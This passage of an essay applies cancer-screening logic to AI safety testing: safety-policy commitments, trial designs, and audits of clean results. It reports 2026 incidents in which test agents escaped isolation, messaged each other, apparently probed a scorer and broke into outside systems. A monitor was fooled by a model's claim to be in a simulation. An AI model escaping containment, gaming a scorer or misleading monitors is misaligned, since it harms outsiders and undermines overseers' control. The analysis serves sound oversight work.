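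A delay of that length is valuable if others use it to prepare. Software companies could fix weaknesses that a restricted model found, leaving attackers fewer to exploit when similar models became freely available. If nobody prepares, the delay may only postpone the harm. Biological threats are harder to prepare for in a few months, because developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment usually takes longer than fixing software.

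Developers do have one advantage over doctors. They can simultaneously correct every copy of a model that they run themselves, and other companies can use any methods they publish.

### Whether a positive result binds anyone

A woman with a positive stool test has a strong reason to get a colonoscopy, because her own life may depend on it. A developer that holds back a dangerous model bears much of the burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Promising in advance to act on a positive result was meant to overcome this conflict.

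PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The February 2026 revision removed that commitment. Anthropic will now maintain some protections, such as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do, and it recommends more demanding ones for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

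The original promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive pause. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be open about these limits than make a promise it would not keep. But they think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

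Other critics focused on trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed Anthropic's honesty but complained that the company would now rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company.

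Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, such a lead will seldom last long.

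Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can act without a binding promise, but not what the company would do if a positive result called for a much longer pause while competitors kept developing AI. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the pace of development. A law could also bind competitors, which no company's own policy can do, but only where the governments that passed it have jurisdiction.

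### The cost of needless precaution

Overtreating cervical lesions is tolerable mainly because the treatment is minor, and the same argument supports adding classifiers when test results are ambiguous. Classifiers will sometimes block honest researchers, but developers can exempt trusted users and loosen the rules if the danger proves smaller than they feared.

Delays are harder to reverse, because nobody can recover the lost time. If Amodei is right that AI will speed up medical research, patients would bear some of the harm from a needless delay. A delay may cost a developer less than companies fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the company announced its delay. But share prices move for many reasons, and they don't measure what users lose by waiting.

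Anthropic's policy also says that a precaution could make the world less safe by giving less careful developers an advantage. This is plausible, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any release. Even the July 2026 version says the situation "has not yet arisen".

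## How anyone would know that AI testing reduces harm

If a developer tests a model, releases it and no disaster follows, the testing may have prevented one, or none would have happened anyway. To address the same uncertainty about screening, cancer researchers randomised people to screening or no screening, compared regions that introduced screening at different times or to different extents, and counted the cancers that appeared after a negative test.

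### What developers could randomise

A trial that counted catastrophes as its outcome would be impossible, even leaving ethics aside. Suppose, using invented figures, that each leading developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and that testing halves it. A trial would need about 4,700 developer-years in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With ten developers, it would last more than 900 years and include about 70 catastrophes. The arms also wouldn't stay separate, because a pathogen made with help from an untested model would also infect customers of the developers that test.

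Misuse is common enough to study in a randomized trial. In the earlier example, 100 of a service's 100 million daily conversations were dangerous. The company could randomly assign users to its current safeguards or to stricter ones, so nobody would have less protection than before. To detect a halving in the rate of dangerous conversations, the trial would need about 47 million conversations in each group, or roughly one day's use in total. It would actually need more, because one determined person may account for many of the dangerous conversations.

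Counting the misuse would be harder. If the trial used each arm's own filter to count misuse, the arm with the better filter could appear to have more of it, just as screening raises the number of cancers diagnosed. Reviewers would have to check both arms in the same way, without knowing which was which. Some people blocked by the stricter safeguards would switch to another company's model, and the trial would wrongly count their misuse as prevented.

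Such a trial would measure the benefit of safeguards. To measure the benefit of testing, a trial would have to randomise which models get tested. A developer could do this with the many versions it trains for internal use, giving a random half an extra evaluation and comparing how often the models in each half exceeded their permissions. The laboratory study by Hong and colleagues was also randomised, but it compared novices with and without AI, so it couldn't show whether testing models reduces harm.

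Developers can also run copies of one model under different conditions, which medical researchers can't do with a patient. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

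Anthropic compared two versions of Claude Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One version then got more training exercises that teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It averaged about 2.8, and the released version about 4.1, on a 1-to-10 scale of how far a model twists evidence to justify its actions, where 1 is best. Both companies made these comparisons in simulations, so the results don't show how much real harm the changes would prevent.

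### Staggered introduction

Cervical cancer deaths fell most in the Nordic countries with the widest organised screening. A similar comparison of AI laws would give much weaker evidence, because developers often release the same model everywhere. A testing law in California can change what people use in Norway, and a cyberattack can start in one country and cause damage in another.

Comparing groups of customers is more promising. A company could divide its customers into ten random groups and give one more group access to a new model each week. Until every group had access, it could compare groups with and without the model, which would separate the model's effect from other changes over the same period. Staggering a new safeguard in the same way would show whether misuse fell as each group received it.

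Companies usually give early access to users they trust, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. This is sensible, but a first month with few problems among trusted users is weak evidence of what would happen with everyone else. Attackers may also need months to get around the safeguards, and by then every group would have access.

Differences that arise without randomisation are harder to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter protections it gave Claude Opus 4 (Zach Stein-Perlman, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*). Comparing misuse of the two models would not show what the protections achieved, because Opus 4 was more capable and probably more attractive to anyone seeking help with a weapon.

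### What happened in the 2026 tests

The most practical of the three methods is to count the failures that follow clean test results, as bowel screening programmes count interval cancers. Several incidents in 2026 show what this would involve.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. To measure the models' maximum hacking ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left out the classifiers that protect its public service. Each agent, a copy of a model that used software tools to work through a task, had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

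The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. OpenAI found that they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet and left one another messages there. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in the messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

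Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises run with a partner company, Irregular. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

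In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident reported by AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

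### Recording what a clean result predicts

An audit of AI testing would need a record of tests that found no problem and a register of incidents, which would correspond to the Dutch screening records and cancer registry. It would also need rules, set in advance, for when to count an incident as a failure of the test.

A developer's record should give the model version, the tools it had, the number of trials and the prediction the developer draws from the result. For example, the developer might predict that the released model, with its safeguards, won't enable an amateur to take over a company's network within six months. The record should also describe an event that would prove the prediction wrong.

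Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers didn't explain why their results implied safety or what would change their minds. Without that explanation, nobody can check a developer's conclusion that a model is safe. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities involving biological and similar weapons, but the only scores it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score it would consider dangerous.

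Outside review has since helped in at least one case. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had seen the unredacted report and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. METR also summarized Anthropic's main claims, including that its assessment found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in the model.

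The fourth incident shows why even a clear claim needs a rule for what would contradict it. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened before Anthropic wrote the sabotage report. Anthropic says none of the four incidents showed a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task, and on that reading the claim about misaligned goals still stands. But someone who took the claim to mean that Opus 4.6 wouldn't break into a stranger's computer would call the incident a miss.

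### The gap between tests and real use

Even a well-explained result may not hold outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. In one study it cites, error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. In another, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that medical models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

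The report also warns that tests before release can't predict every way a model might fail. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about the report, adds that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. An audit avoids part of this problem because it counts what models do in real use, whatever the reason their behaviour differs from testing.

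### Deciding which incidents are misses

The 2026 incidents don't all count against the same test.

| What people knew or had checked | What happened | How an audit might class it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long cyberattacks | OpenAI's models attacked real systems | Correct positive |
| OpenAI had tested the isolated computers its agents worked in | Agents escaped through unknown flaws | Miss by the isolation test |
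| An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May | The leaders handling a related outage in July did not know, and testing resumed | Positive result without follow-up |
| Anthropic's checks of Mythos 5's behaviour gave no warning of a problem this severe | Mythos 5 published a malicious package | Miss by the behaviour test |
| Anthropic and Irregular had not fully checked for internet access | Models reached the internet | No result to audit |

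The capability tests performed fairly well in this case. The failures were in testing how models would behave and whether the test systems could contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A more sensitive test would have helped little with the signs that OpenAI's staff had already seen.

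The Mythos 5 break-in resembles a cancer that was visible on an earlier scan. It happened during Anthropic's regular pre-release tests, so the evidence was in the company's own records. An audit that counted only new incidents after release would miss such cases.

### Finding the incidents

Bowel cancers usually cause symptoms eventually, but a break-in by an AI model may go unnoticed. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office also saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident took about seven months to find.

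OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. An audit could take part of its count from such a monitor, but the monitor can include only incidents that someone has noticed and disclosed. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

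METR's work at OpenAI shows that outside investigators still depend heavily on the company. They had six days on site and about 1,300 full records of agents' work. OpenAI limited the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks and will let Anthropic employees share confidential information with it.

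Few clean results will be available at first. If developers recorded 20 and no incident followed any of them, up to 14% of such results could still be wrong, by the repetition formula. A low number of incidents could also mean that safeguards had worked or that nobody had tried to misuse the models. Nobody knows how many AI incidents to expect without testing, so there is no baseline like the one for the Dutch interval cancers.

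Developers can learn more from each incident by running their monitors on its records. When Anthropic did this, a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor had treated this as true.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This incident may be too favourable a test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from it to improve its monitoring. Testing the monitors on a different incident would be fairer.

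### Harm done by testing

The break-ins also count as harms of testing, just as a perforation counts as a harm of colonoscopy. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 4 per 100,000. The rate of perforation is about 53 per 100,000 people who have a colonoscopy as their first test. This comparison is too favorable to AI testing, because one run can harm many outsiders, none of whom agreed to the test or stood to benefit from it directly.

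Testers have to turn off the usual safeguards to learn what a model could do if someone got past them. But they can isolate the test properly, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its incidents. Stopping evaluations wouldn't remove the danger, because OpenAI's agents first found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training, in May.

### Testing without proof

Developers can start testing before anyone has proved that it reduces harm, because a test can improve a decision as long as its result could change what the developer does. The expected improvement is called the value of information.

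Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and holding back any model causes a loss of 20. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Without a test, the expected loss is 10 from releasing the model and 20 from holding it back, so the developer releases it.

Now suppose the developer uses a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and holds the model back only if the result is positive. The chance of a positive result is 12.5%, with 8% from dangerous models and 4.5% from safe ones. Holding the model back after a positive result adds 12.5% × 20 = 2.5 to the expected loss, and the 2% chance of missing a dangerous model adds 2% × 100 = 2. The total is 4.5, compared with 10 without the test, so the test reduces the expected loss by 5.5 units, not counting the resources needed to run it.

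| Assumptions | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Holding back prevents only half the harm | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity is 20% | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| The developer releases the model whatever the result | 10 | 0 |

If running a test causes 1 unit of harm, including any accidents, a test with 20% sensitivity does more harm than good. A developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of how much its tests miss, which an audit could provide.

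Stein-Perlman worries about the last row because he doubts that companies' test results affect their decisions much. Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 somewhat supports his doubt. Its tests showed slightly worse behaviour in the version without the boundary exercises, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Even so, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that test results can help build support for new safety requirements.

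The calculation also assumes that acting on a positive result prevents harm. The same assumption made neuroblastoma screening look worthwhile until researchers compared death rates.
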